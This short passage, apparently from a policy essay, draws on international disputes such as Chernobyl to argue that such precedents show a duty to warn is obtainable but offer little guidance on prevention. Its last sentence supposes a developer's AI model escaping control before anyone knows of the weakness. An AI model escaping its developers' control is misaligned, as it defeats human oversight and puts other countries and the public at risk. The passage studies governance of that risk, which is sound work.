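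The cases show that international discussion can achieve something even when the host state resists. They also suggest that a duty to warn is easier to obtain than outside control of how a facility operates, though the evidence for this is mainly Chernobyl. They provide much less evidence about prevention, because in each dispute outsiders already knew about the practice or the damage when they began to object. When a developer's weakness is undiscovered and its model has not yet escaped, other governments have no known practice or damage to object to.
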